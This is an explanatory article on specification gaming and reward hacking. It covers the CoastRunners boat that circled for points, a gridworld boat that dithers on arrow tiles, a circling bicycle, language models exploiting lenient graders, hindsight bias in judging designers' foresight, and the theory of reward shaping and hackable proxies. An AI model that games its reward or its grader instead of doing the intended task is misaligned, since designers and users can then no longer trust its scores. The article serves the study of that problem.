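# How well designers foresee loopholes in objectives they wrote themselves

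## What a written objective is and how it gets exploited

Designers who train AI systems write a rule that scores behavior, instead of programming the behavior they want step by step. They then run a search that tries many behaviors and keeps those with high scores. This method suits tasks that people can judge more easily than they can describe, such as walking, playing a game or writing a useful summary. But the search responds only to the score, so it may settle on a high-scoring behavior that the designers never had in mind. Researchers have reported many systems that settled on such behaviors, often to their designers' surprise.

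### Objectives, optimizers and returns

The *objective* is the written rule. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, it is a reward function. In artificial evolution, which breeds candidate solutions over many generations, it is a fitness function. For language models trained to write software, it is often a suite of tests or a set of grading rules. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a brief for policymakers, describes an objective function as an expression of how well a model achieves a goal that a human has specified. The *designer* is the person or team who wrote or chose the objective and knows what it should achieve. The *optimizer* is the process that searches for high-scoring behavior.

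The *environment* is everything the objective applies to, such as a simulator, a game, a computer system or the physical world. In reinforcement learning, the agent is the learner that chooses actions, and the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes the environment as "everything outside the agent". At each step the agent acts, the environment changes, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The *return* is the total reward over a whole run. Reinforcement learning tries to make the return as large as possible, even if that means a low reward on some steps. The *optimum* is the behavior that scores highest on a given objective in a given environment.

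*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a set of miniature test worlds built at the AI laboratory DeepMind. One of them, a boat race, shows how these parts fit together. The board is five squares by five, with a track of eight tiles around a wall in the middle. Four of the tiles are corners, and the four between them carry arrows that point clockwise. The boat starts in a corner and moves one tile at a time for 100 steps. It loses 1 point for each step and earns 3 for entering an arrow tile in the direction of its arrow. The designers want the boat to sail clockwise around the track as fast as it can.

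A boat that does this enters an arrow tile on every second step, which makes 50 entries in 100 steps and a return of 50 × 3 − 100 = 50. But a boat could instead move onto the first arrow tile, step back into the corner, and repeat this to the end. It would also enter an arrow tile on every second step, so its return would also be 50. The two boats get the same reward at every step (+2, −1, +2, −1 and so on), so nobody could tell from the rewards which one was racing.

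| Behavior over 100 steps | Rewarded entries | Return | Net laps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sails clockwise without a mistake | 50 | 50 | 12.5 |
| Sails clockwise but wastes two steps against a wall | 49 | 47 | 12.25 |
| Steps on and off one arrow tile | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Leike and colleagues used a second score, hidden from the agent, to measure net clockwise motion around the track. They trained two standard reinforcement learning algorithms on the visible reward for a million steps each. Both learned to collect a high return, but they did it by moving back and forth instead of racing. But in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026), ten networks trained on the same reward rule all learned to circle the track. The two behaviors earn exactly the same reward, so the details of training presumably decide which one emerges.

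This objective is easy to read. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) tests language models on the same board, and one of its prompts states the whole objective in two short sentences, one for the 3 points and one for the penalty on each step. The flaw is that the rule rewards entering a tile but has no extra penalty for backing out of it.

### Specification gaming and reward hacking

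The standard name for such behavior is *specification gaming*, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define in a DeepMind post of the same name as "behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". A *loophole* is a way to score highly on an objective without doing what the designer intended, and an *exploit* is a particular behavior that uses one. In the boat race, the loophole is the free step backwards and the exploit is the dithering.

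Animals and people exploited loopholes in objectives before machine learning existed. Rudner and Toner describe a captive dolphin in Mississippi that earned fish by bringing trash to its handler. The dolphin stored trash in a corner of its habitat and tore off small pieces, each of which earned it another fish. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a student who copies a classmate's homework because right answers are rewarded.

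A surprising behavior is not necessarily an exploit. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that went against what Go players learn from childhood, and the move helped it win the game. People don't call this specification gaming, because the designers wanted wins and the rules of Go define a win completely. Krakovna and colleagues place AlphaGo's move and the exploits on one spectrum, ordered by how correct the specification is, and concede that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. Classifying a behavior therefore requires knowing what the designer meant, which the written objective does not contain.

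Much of the training literature uses the term *reward hacking* instead of *specification gaming*, and researchers disagree on how the two relate. Reward hacking was in use as a term by 2016, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* illustrated it with an agent that gets extremely high reward by exploiting a buffer overflow (a bug that lets a program write outside its allotted memory) in its own reward function. To the agent, the paper argues, the overflow is just part of how the environment works. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) uses reward hacking to cover both reward gaming, in which the agent exploits an error in the reward function, and reward tampering, in which it interferes with the process that computes the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of unexpected behavior in AI systems, treats reward hacking and specification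 gaming as the same thing. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses reward hacking for what a model learns during training and specification gaming for what a finished model does when it exploits flaws in a task it is given. The choice of term matters little for the question of human foresight, because in each usage someone wrote a rule and a system satisfied it in a way the author did not want.

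*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It occurs when optimizing an imperfect proxy reward function leads to poor performance on the true reward function, which measures what the designer cares about. A proxy is "unhackable" if an increase in its expected return can never lower the expected true return. The proxy in the boat race is hackable. A boat that sails around the track but wastes two steps has a return of 47 and completes 12.25 laps. If training shifts it to dithering, its return rises to 50 and its laps fall to zero.

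### The CoastRunners boat race

Leike and colleagues modelled their board on a real case, which has become the most familiar example in the field. In December 2016 the AI company OpenAI released *Universe*, a software platform on which AI agents could play browser games and use other programs as a person does, by watching the screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. OpenAI trained agents on games including CoastRunners, a motorboat race. Later that month, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described what happened in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016).

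Most people understand the goal of CoastRunners as finishing the course quickly and, if possible, ahead of the other boats. The game does not directly reward progress around the course, but gives players points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI assumed the score would still reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, presumably because a boat that follows the route hits the targets on its way, so it included the game in an internal benchmark of how well reinforcement learning systems play racing games.

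The assumption failed because of how the targets were laid out. Off the main line of the race was an isolated lagoon where a boat could turn in a large circle and hit three targets, which reappeared some time after being knocked over. The trained agent stayed in the lagoon and circled, timing its passes to hit each target just as it reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. Its score was still on average 20 percent higher than that of human players, and higher than a boat could reach by completing the course in the normal way. Clark and Amodei gave no raw scores and did not say how many people had played, so the 20 percent is hard to interpret exactly. The comparison with completing the course matters more, because it shows that circling in the lagoon scored higher than racing, whereas racing and dithering tie on the miniature board.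 A stronger optimizer would have been even more likely to end up in the lagoon.

Later accounts have changed the story in ways that affect what it can show about designers. Krakovna and colleagues write that the agent received a "shaping reward" for hitting green blocks along the track. A shaping reward is an extra reward for intermediate steps, which designers add when the agent reaches the final goal too rarely for the optimizer to learn from it. It can change which behavior is optimal unless it is "potential-based", which means, roughly, that the agent gains reward when it reaches a position and loses the same amount when it leaves. Dharna and colleagues call CoastRunners an Atari game and explain that researchers conventionally used the in-game score as the reward in the standard Atari collection. Neither description matches OpenAI's own account, in which the points were part of the game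 itself and its makers had placed the targets for human players. Universe had no access to the internals of browser games like this one, and an image-recognition model read the score off the screen.

OpenAI therefore chose this objective rather than writing it, which makes CoastRunners a weaker test of authors' foresight than its fame suggests. The people who picked the score could state the objective in one sentence (maximize the number on the screen), but they did not have the game's code. On the other hand, the boat used no hidden bug, and anyone who explored the game could have found the targets, the points and the lagoon.

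Dharna and colleagues say the agent probably would not have learned to circle if the targets had stood in slightly different places, or if the course had had no lagoon. They conclude that one has to analyze a reward function together with its whole environment. "Maximize the score" was a bad objective on this map but would have been a good one on another. A designer can therefore often close a loophole by changing either the objective or the environment. OpenAI could have rewarded progress along the course, or kept the score and used a game in which targets do not return.

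While developing *Gym Retro*, a later platform for older video games, OpenAI found numerous games besides CoastRunners in which the agent learned to farm points instead of completing the implicit mission. In a speech published as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) recalled that Amodei was delighted by the circling boat because it "explains the safety problem". Clark saw no difference between that boat and a language model optimizing for some confusing reward that correlates with being helpful. He is claiming that the two share a mechanism, though a game score is a far simpler objective than anything used to train a language model today.

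### Readable rules and unexpected behavior

Rudner and Toner distinguish three levels of specification, which help locate what went wrong. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, such as a robot moving a mug across a room within a certain time without breaking anything. The design specification is the objective the designer gives the system, such as a formula that rewards distance from other objects and penalizes delay. The revealed specification is what the system does. OpenAI knew its ideal specification, a boat that races well, and its design specification, the score, but did not foresee the revealed one. Krakovna and colleagues suspect that designers seldom make the false assumptions behind such failures explicitly, and that the relevant details more often "simply never occurred to the designer".

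The famous cases alone don't show how often designers miss what their own objectives reward, or whether they could do better if they tried. This is partly because people retell the surprises and rarely write up the objectives that worked as planned.

How well designers foresee loopholes may matter for AI systems that can describe their own goals. If such a system reports its goal truthfully, the person reading the report is in much the same position as OpenAI was with the CoastRunners score. They can read the goal but still have to work out what a capable system would do to achieve it. Some conclude that people could not reliably judge whether an honestly stated goal is safe. Others dispute this because a person who questions an AI system about its goal may have ways of checking that the designers of a reward function lacked.

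## What counts as foreseeing a loophole

OpenAI described the circling boat as "unexpected behavior", which suggests that the team failed to foresee it. Testing that, or counting how often designers foresee loopholes, requires deciding what a designer has to know and when. *Foresight* means identifying a loophole before the optimizer reveals it. But "identifying" could mean anything from having a vague worry to making an exact forecast, and a designer can miss a loophole for reasons that have little to do with ability.

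### Four degrees of foresight

Suppose a designer has written the reward rule for the miniature boat race but has not yet trained anything on it. She could foresee the problem at any of four levels of precision.

| Degree | What she might write before training | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting trouble | "This reward may not produce a boat that races." | Many runs without any trouble |
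| Naming the kind of failure | "The boat may collect points without completing laps." | Many runs in which the boat races or fails differently |
| Naming the exploit | "Stepping on and off one arrow tile earns as much as racing." | A sum that gives a lower return |
| Predicting the find | "This algorithm will learn to step on and off an arrow tile." | A run in which it learns something else |

Anyone who has read about reward hacking can expect trouble from any objective without insight into the particular one, and one good run would not prove them wrong. Naming the kind of failure is more useful because the designer then knows what to measure. If she worries that the boat may collect points without completing laps, she can count laps, as Leike and colleagues did with their hidden score. She will then catch a boat that moves back and forth to collect points, even if she never thought of that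 behavior.

Naming an exploit means describing a behavior precisely enough that someone else could act it out and collect the score. This is a claim about the objective and its environment, so the designer can check it without any training, in this case by adding up points. Predicting that the optimizer will find the exploit is also a claim about the optimizer, and it can be wrong even when the exploit is real. On the miniature board, some learners dithered and others circled the track, so a designer who always predicted dithering would have been right that the loophole existed but wrong about what some of the learners did.

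Strictly speaking, a designer foresees a loophole only if she can name the exploit. Weaker knowledge is enough for some decisions. For example, a designer who just expects trouble can still refuse to run the system. But if she expects trouble from every objective, she will also refuse the ones that would have worked, so a fair score has to count false alarms.

### False alarms

A designer who lists a hundred exploits for every objective will name some real ones, so her record should include both the share of the optimizer's exploits that she listed and the share of her listed exploits that the optimizer used. If the optimizer uses only one exploit, a designer who listed it among a hundred and a colleague who listed it among two have both caught it, but the colleague had a much better idea of which loophole to repair.

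In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied 14 patterns of worthless answer that language models sometimes accept when grading mathematics problems, such as a lone curly bracket or the words "Thought process:". They taught a small model to produce each pattern occasionally, then trained it against seven graders in 33 runs. The model came to exploit the pattern in only 14 of the 462 pairings of a pattern with a run, so a designer who had predicted that it would exploit every pattern in every run would have been right 3 percent of the time. Some graders accepted hardly any of the patterns, so a designer could have shortened the list by testing the grader first. But in other runs the grader readily accepted a pattern and the model still did not come to exploit it within the 300 training steps.

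These false alarms are of two kinds. If a designer names a behavior that would not have scored highly, she has misunderstood the objective or the environment. If the behavior would have scored highly but the optimizer never tried it, she was right about the loophole, and a longer run or a stronger optimizer might still find it. Researchers can often tell the two apart by scripting the behavior and checking its score.

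### Four designers and a boat

Four hypothetical designers each train a simulated robot arm to sort parcels. All four write the same objective, which gives one point whenever a parcel lands in the right bin. The objective has a loophole, because the arm earns another point each time it lifts a sorted parcel out of its bin and drops it back in.

Anna wrote the rule in five minutes, started the run and went home. On Monday the video of the arm juggling one parcel astonished her. She had never looked for an exploit, so her case can't show whether a designer who looked would have found it. It belongs in a count of how often optimizers surprise designers in ordinary work, but not in an estimate of how well people can foresee loopholes when they try. A skeptic could attribute most of the famous cases to designers like Anna. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* considers a similar objection, that bad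 objectives merely reflect the incompetence of individual designers, and answers that they have general causes, such as goals whose achievement a system can only partly observe. Settling that dispute would require cases in which competent people searched hard and still missed the exploit.

Ben noticed the juggling trick while he was writing the rule, but he left the rule alone because he thought the optimizer would never find the trick in so short a run. He was wrong about the optimizer, and anyone who saw only the video would think his case was the same as Anna's. Researchers also leave loopholes open on purpose. Leike and colleagues did so in their test worlds to see what agents do when the visible reward and the hidden score differ. *Concrete Problems* proposes "trip wires", which are weaknesses that designers plant and monitor so that they can stop an agent that uses one. Lyu and colleagues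 tested their own method with a grader that accepted any answer outside the required format, and the model exploited it.

Carla ran a ten-minute trial, saw the arm juggling, and changed the rule so that each parcel earned a point only once. Her main run went well. This was a repair, because she learned of the loophole by watching the optimizer exploit it. It would have been foresight if she had discovered the trick herself while steering the arm by hand. Much engineering relies on repairs like Carla's, and *Concrete Problems* notes that testing can expose an obviously broken advertising system at the cost of some temporary revenue. Her method works only if the trial uses few resources and does no harm, and if the exploit turns up during it.

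Before the run, David listed a hundred possible exploits, including the juggling trick at number 61. Anna had not named the trick. But until someone works out how many of the other 99 would have scored highly, his list is poor evidence that he understands the objective better than she does.

The CoastRunners team is hard to place among these designers. In June 2016, six months before the post about the boat, Amodei and several colleagues had published *Concrete Problems*. It describes a cleaning robot that earns reward for cleaning up messes and may therefore make messes in order to clean them. The boat did nearly the same thing by repeatedly hitting targets that kept coming back. Amodei, who co-wrote the post with Clark, had thus named the kind of failure in advance, though not for this game. Clark and Amodei mention no earlier warning about the lagoon and no prediction of what the agent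 would do, so there is no sign that anyone named this exploit. They also don't mention anyone searching the course for one. Since the game was meant for an internal benchmark, the team had little reason to search. They may have been in Anna's position, in which case the boat is weak evidence about what a careful team would have missed.

### What a designer's surprise can show

The best evidence that nobody at OpenAI had predicted the circling is that the team called it unexpected. Many other cases rest on similar statements. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 32 anecdotes from researchers who run artificial evolution on computers. They define surprise broadly as observing an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, whether those come from intuition, past experience or theory. They stress that surprise is part of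 the experimenter's subjective experience, and argue that experimenters are well placed to report it.

A designer's surprise at an exploit is good evidence that she hadn't confidently predicted it, since she knows best what she expected. But surprise rules out only a confident prediction. One designer may be surprised because she never thought about loopholes, and another because he underrated the optimizer. A third, who expected a boat-racing agent to farm points somehow, could still be startled to see its boat on fire in a lagoon. Reports of surprise don't distinguish these designers, although one of them had identified the loophole. Lehman and colleagues also selected the anecdotes in their collection from 90 that researchers sent in response to a call.

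Another weakness of reports of surprise is that people write them after the event. Lehman and colleagues warn about *hindsight bias*, the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. They ask readers to give the original experimenters some leeway, because many of the anecdotes make sense afterwards and readers may think the exploits were obvious.

### Hindsight bias

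The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this bias in experiments first published in 1975. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper, describes how he gave students in Israel short passages about unfamiliar events, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each event had four possible outcomes. A "before" group read only the passage. Four "after" groups read the passage plus a sentence stating which outcome had happened. Each of these groups read a different outcome, so three of the four received false information. All the students then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the passage.

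Students who read no outcome gave a British victory a probability of 33.8 percent, while students who read that the British had won gave it 57.2 percent. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, and in every one, students who had read that an outcome happened thought it more likely. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points. The reported outcome also changed which facts seemed important. On a seven-point scale, students who believed that the British had won rated the importance of a sentence about British officers learning caution only after sharp reverses at 5.78, while those who believed that the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. Similarly, the layout of the targets may look like the crucial fact about CoastRunners to anyone who already knows about the lagoon.

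His next two experiments are closer to what people do when they judge a designer's foresight. In one, 80 students read an outcome and were asked to answer as if they didn't know it. They still rated that outcome 9.2 points higher on average than students who really hadn't known, which is slightly but not significantly less than 10.8. In the other, 94 students had to guess the answers of students who did not know the outcome. Those who had read an outcome guessed that these students would give it a probability 8.7 points higher, on average, than students who had read none guessed. A reader who thinks that OpenAI should have foreseen the lagoon is making a similar guess about what other people could have known.

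Fischhoff also reports a study in which people estimated how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Mao, just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They remembered their estimates as higher than they had been for events they believed had happened, and lower for events they believed had not. A designer who says "I thought it might do that" may be misremembering in the same way.

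The size of hindsight bias is uncertain. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, which psychologists would call small to medium. But FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat Fischhoff's own study and two failures. In the success, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on ignoring a known outcome with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60. Seda and colleagues (2025), in a preprint titled *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, and an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled all the comparisons. The other failure has a very similar title and summary and may describe the same project. The bias is probably real, but it is too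 small to make a designer who thought an exploit impossible remember being sure of it.

Hindsight bias may be stronger for loopholes than for the Gurkhas. Fischhoff's students considered four outcomes that he had listed for them. A designer has no such list before a run, and may miss an exploit because it never occurs to her. Anyone who hears about it afterwards learns of the possibility and the outcome together. This is a conjecture, but *Hindsight Bias*, a research review by Roese and Vohs (2012), gives it some support. The review reports that a surprising outcome can strengthen the bias, but only if people work out a coherent explanation for it. Many exploits are easy to explain once someone has pointed them out.

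Hindsight bias should also affect designers' own reports, by making them remember exploits as less surprising than they were. If so, a claim to have foreseen an exploit deserves more suspicion than an admission of surprise. However, Roese and Vohs list the wish to avoid blame among the motives that shape hindsight judgments, and a designer whose system misbehaved has a reason to say that nobody could have predicted it. Mazursky and Ofir (1990), in *I could never have expected it to happen*, also reported that the bias can reverse after unexpected events, so that people exaggerate how little they expected them. Critics replied that the experiments had asked people to rate the quality of products, while research on hindsight bias asks how likely events were. It is therefore hard to say whether designers' reports overstate or understate their surprise.

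### The record that would settle a case

Asking readers to allow for hindsight bias probably does not help much. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's look back at the field he started, concludes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct what they knew at the time might. Psychologists measure how far someone's memory of a judgment has shifted by comparing it with an answer the person recorded before the event, as Roese and Vohs explain, and the same method would work for designers.

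Ideally, the designer would record her predictions in a dated document before any optimizer had run on the objective. She would state the exact objective and environment, the optimizer and the length of the run. She would also say how she had searched for loopholes and for how long, because an empty list after a week of searching is stronger evidence that she couldn't foresee any than an empty list after five minutes. She would describe each exploit in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it, estimate the probability that the optimizer would find it, and note any she meant to leave open. After the run, someone else would compare the document with what the optimizer did. If the optimizer hadn't used some of the predicted exploits, that person would script them to check whether they would have scored highly.

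Anna's document would be blank, with five minutes as her search time. Ben's would list the juggling trick with a low probability. Carla's would be dated after her trial. David would have to give a probability for each of his hundred entries, which would show whether he had any idea which ones mattered. Lyu and colleagues kept part of such a record when they wrote down, before some of their runs, which pattern the model would exploit first and roughly when. For the parcel arm, the single line "It will lift parcels out of the bin and drop them back in, 60 percent" would be enough if it had the right date.

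## Why understanding an objective does not reveal what maximizes it

Checking a prediction like the one about the parcel arm takes a minute of arithmetic, but thinking of the behavior is harder. An objective scores every possible behavior, including those the designer has never considered, so she can understand every word of it and still not know which behavior scores highest.

### From single rewards to totals

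Part of the difficulty is that designers usually write a reward for each step, while reinforcement learning maximizes the return. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* gives the example of an agent that has to reach a goal square on a grid. If every move costs 1 point until the agent arrives, the return is minus the number of moves, so the task is to arrive quickly. Suppose instead that each move toward the goal earns 1 point and every other move earns nothing. This sounds as sensible, but the return is now the number of moves toward the goal, and the agent can make more of them by never arriving.

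Knox compares two car trips by adding up the rewards for each. A car that earns 1 point for each stretch of progress and loses 1 for crashing gets 3 points if it drives four stretches and then crashes. A car that stays parked gets 0, so crashing scores higher. He and his colleagues made this comparison for nine published reward functions for self-driving cars, and in seven of them a drive that ended in a crash halfway to the destination scored higher than staying parked. They found this without training anything, so the designers could have found it too.

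The total also depends on how the environment responds to the agent's actions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) keeps the reward fixed and compares two models of the environment. It calls them exploitable if one *policy* (a rule for choosing actions) has a higher return than another under the first model but a lower return under the second. If policies may change over time, the paper proves, any two models are exploitable unless they rank all policies the same way or one of them makes all policies equally good. Suppose a designer's picture of the environment differs from the real one, perhaps because of a bug in her simulator. Outside those two cases, she will put some pair of policies in the wrong order even if she understands the reward perfectly, though the proof doesn't establish whether that pair matters.

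### One exploit is enough

The article *Unforeseen maximum* on Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covered AI alignment, describes a programmer who compares the options she can think of and finds that the highest-scoring one is good. But the AI system searches a larger set of options, which may contain a bad one that scores even higher.

The article's example is a 2009 talk in which the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that AI systems should maximize the gain in compression of their sensory data. Roughly, a system would score well by discovering patterns that let it summarize its observations more briefly. Schmidhuber expected such a system to do science and make art. In the question session, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, suggested that it would instead build a device that encrypts monotonous streams of ones and zeros and later reveals the key. The data would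 look random and be impossible to compress until the key was revealed, then shrink to almost nothing, so the gain would be enormous.

Nobody built such a system, and Arbital tells the story from the critic's side. The story is also evidence that people can foresee exploits, since a listener named one while knowing little more than the objective. Arbital suggests that Schmidhuber missed it because people search for options they would like themselves, and encrypting ones and zeros is less attractive than doing science. This explanation is plausible, but the article gives no experimental evidence for it.

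To be sure that an objective is safe, a designer has to show that every behavior that scores at least as high as the intended one is acceptable, while the optimizer has to find only one that isn't. In the miniature boat race, a boat that can move in four directions at each of 100 steps has 4<sup>100</sup> possible sequences of moves, or about 10<sup>60</sup>. The designer can still work out the highest possible return. There is a corner between any two neighboring arrow tiles, so the boat can't enter arrow tiles on two consecutive steps. It can enter at most 50 in 100 steps, which limits the return to 50. Racing reaches that maximum, so she could prove in a few lines that it is an optimum. But her proof would not show that moving back and forth also reaches the maximum.

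The asymmetry is smaller than it appears from these numbers. The designer did not have to check 10<sup>60</sup> runs, because one observation about neighboring tiles ruled out every score above 50. The optimizer has to find an exploit through training, and the language model that Lyu and colleagues trained usually failed to find one even when a grader would have accepted it.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

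In one of the oldest examples in reinforcement learning, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*). In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving toward the goal but "did not punish it for driving away from it" (as quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point.

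An example with invented numbers shows why riding in circles earned reward. Suppose the goal is 1,000 meters away, and the bicycle earns 1 point for each meter it gets closer and loses nothing when it gets farther away. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 points. If the bicycle instead rides in a circle with a radius of 30 meters, each lap takes it 60 meters closer to the goal and then 60 meters farther away, so it earns 60 points per lap. After 17 laps, or about 3.2 kilometers, it has earned 1,020 points and is back where it started.

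Even a designer who had predicted the circling would not have known the best exploit. Circling earns only about a third of a point per meter. The bicycle could earn half a point per meter by riding 500 meters toward the goal, riding back, and repeating this. No long ride can do much better, since the bicycle has to retreat almost as far as it advances.

Adding a reward for arriving may not solve the problem. Klassen's slides give an example with a track of four places in a row and a goal at the end. Each step loses 1 point, each step toward the goal earns a bonus of 3, and reaching the goal earns 100. A bicycle that starts at the far end and rides straight to the goal collects 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106 points. One that keeps stepping forward and back nets 1 point every two steps, so it passes the first bicycle's total after a little more than 200 steps. A larger reward for arriving would only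 delay this, unless something else limits the length of the ride.

### A bonus that cannot change the optimum

The bicycle's bonus is a shaping reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which shaping rewards leave the optimum unchanged. The designer first assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state s. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares the potential to a topographic map that guides the agent uphill. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the bonus

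F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives one step later counts γ times as much. The theorem is that, with any bonus of this form, the combined reward and the original reward have the same optimal policies.

For the bicycle, let the potential be minus the distance to the goal in meters, so that it is −1,000 at the start and 0 at the goal. With γ set to 1 for simplicity, each meter toward the goal now earns 1 point and each meter away loses 1 point, so a lap earns 60 points and loses 60.

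| Ride | Distance ridden | Points with no penalty for riding away | Points with the potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 1,000 m | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 17 laps of the circle | 3,204 m | 1,020 | 0 |
| 17 laps, then straight to the goal | 4,204 m | 2,020 | 1,000 |
| Ten trips of 500 m toward the goal and back | 10,000 m | 5,000 | 0 |

On Klassen's track, with the same change, a step back loses 4 points instead of 1. Stepping forward and back now loses 2 points, the same as it would without any bonus.

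The general proof needs only a sum. Over three steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of the states in between cancel, because each of them appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. After T steps the total is γ<sup>T</sup>Φ(s<sub>T</sub>) − Φ(s₀), so it depends only on where the run started, where it ended and how long it took. If γ is less than 1 and the bicycle reaches the goal, where the potential is 0, the total is −Φ(s₀), which is 1,000 points. If it circles forever, γ<sup>T</sup> shrinks toward zero and the total again approaches 1,000. The bonus adds the same amount to both rides, so it can't make circling the better one. (Without discounting, the theorem also requires that every run eventually ends.)

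In this case the designer has complete foresight about the bonus. She doesn't have to think of circles, ovals or trips back and forth, because the proof covers every possible ride. It also holds in any environment that fits the mathematical model, so she doesn't need to know where the walls and hills are.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from adding a potential-based bonus or multiplying the reward by a positive number, any change to the reward may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024) states that any bonus without the potential-based form changes the optimum in at least one environment. It may be harmless in others. On a one-way road, for example, the original bicycle bonus would do no damage, because the bicycle could never ride away from the goal and collect the same points again.

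### What the proof leaves open

The theorem preserves the optimum of the original reward, so it helps only if that reward was right. It could not repair the miniature boat race, for instance, because a full lap returns the boat to its starting point. A potential that depends only on the boat's position would therefore add nothing for a lap, just as it adds nothing for stepping back and forth.

The theorem also doesn't predict what an agent will learn. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents to cross a nine-by-nine grid while seeing only a small area around themselves. In one task, the agent had to find the single gap in a line of lava, and stepping into the lava ended the attempt with no reward. They calculated that, with a bonus only for getting closer to the goal, moving back and forth between two squares would be worth about 2.0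 in discounted return, comparable to reaching the goal. None of the agents learned the task in 20 runs with this kind of bonus.

Potential-based bonuses did better, but not always. The proof requires a potential of zero wherever a run ends, including in the lava. Since every other square had a negative potential, stepping into the lava raised the agent's potential. Halfway to the goal, with a potential based on straight-line distance, that step gave an immediate bonus of about 0.5, while the best step toward the goal gave about 0.12. Stepping into the lava is still never optimal, as the theorem guarantees, because the bonuses over a whole run add up to the same amount whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, and only an agent that reaches the goal gets the task reward. A designer who compared only the two immediate bonuses might wrongly conclude that the agent should step into the lava.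 Even so, this potential more than doubled the number of lava deaths early in training.

A potential based on the shortest path around obstacles helped agents learn the lava task faster, but in an easier task with walls instead of lava, some agents with the smaller field of view got stuck in loops and never learned. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar failure. In some of its runs the potential was strongly negative, so agents got a large bonus whenever a run ended, even if it had only timed out. Some agents got stuck going back and forth into the square where an earlier run had timed out.

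Designers also have to use the theorem to benefit from it. Knox found shaping rewards in 13 of 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. He had full details for eight of those 13, and none of the eight used a recognized safe method or discussed whether its shaping was safe.

### When one reward can stand in for another

Ng and colleagues started from a reward that was already correct. But designers often can't write down everything they care about, so they use a simpler reward as a proxy. Skalse and colleagues asked when this is safe. Under their definition, a proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders.

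Their main example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that gives a point each for only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because any set of rooms that scores higher on it includes at least one more of those two rooms, which makes up for a dirty kitchen. A proxy that gives a point only for the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the other two. Small differences can also matter. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points to the owner, a proxy that gives 1 point for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it gives more points for cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 to the owner, than for cleaning only the kitchen.

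In these examples, the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can decide at random, the proxy that ignores the kitchen can give the worse robot a higher score. A robot that cleans only the attic, on half of all days, averages 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. One that cleans the attic on 40 percent of days and the kitchen every day averages 0.4 on the proxy but 1.4 on the true reward.

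The first theorem by Skalse and colleagues generalizes this to environments with finitely many states and actions, and to rewards that depend only on the current state and action. The set of policies must contain an *open set*, which roughly means some policy together with all slight variations of its probabilities. If neither reward gives every policy the same return, the proxy is then unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. A policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so if two rewards use weights that point in different directions, some small change of policy will raise one return and lower the other. The result still holds when only policies close to the best proxy score are considered, because that set also contains an open set.

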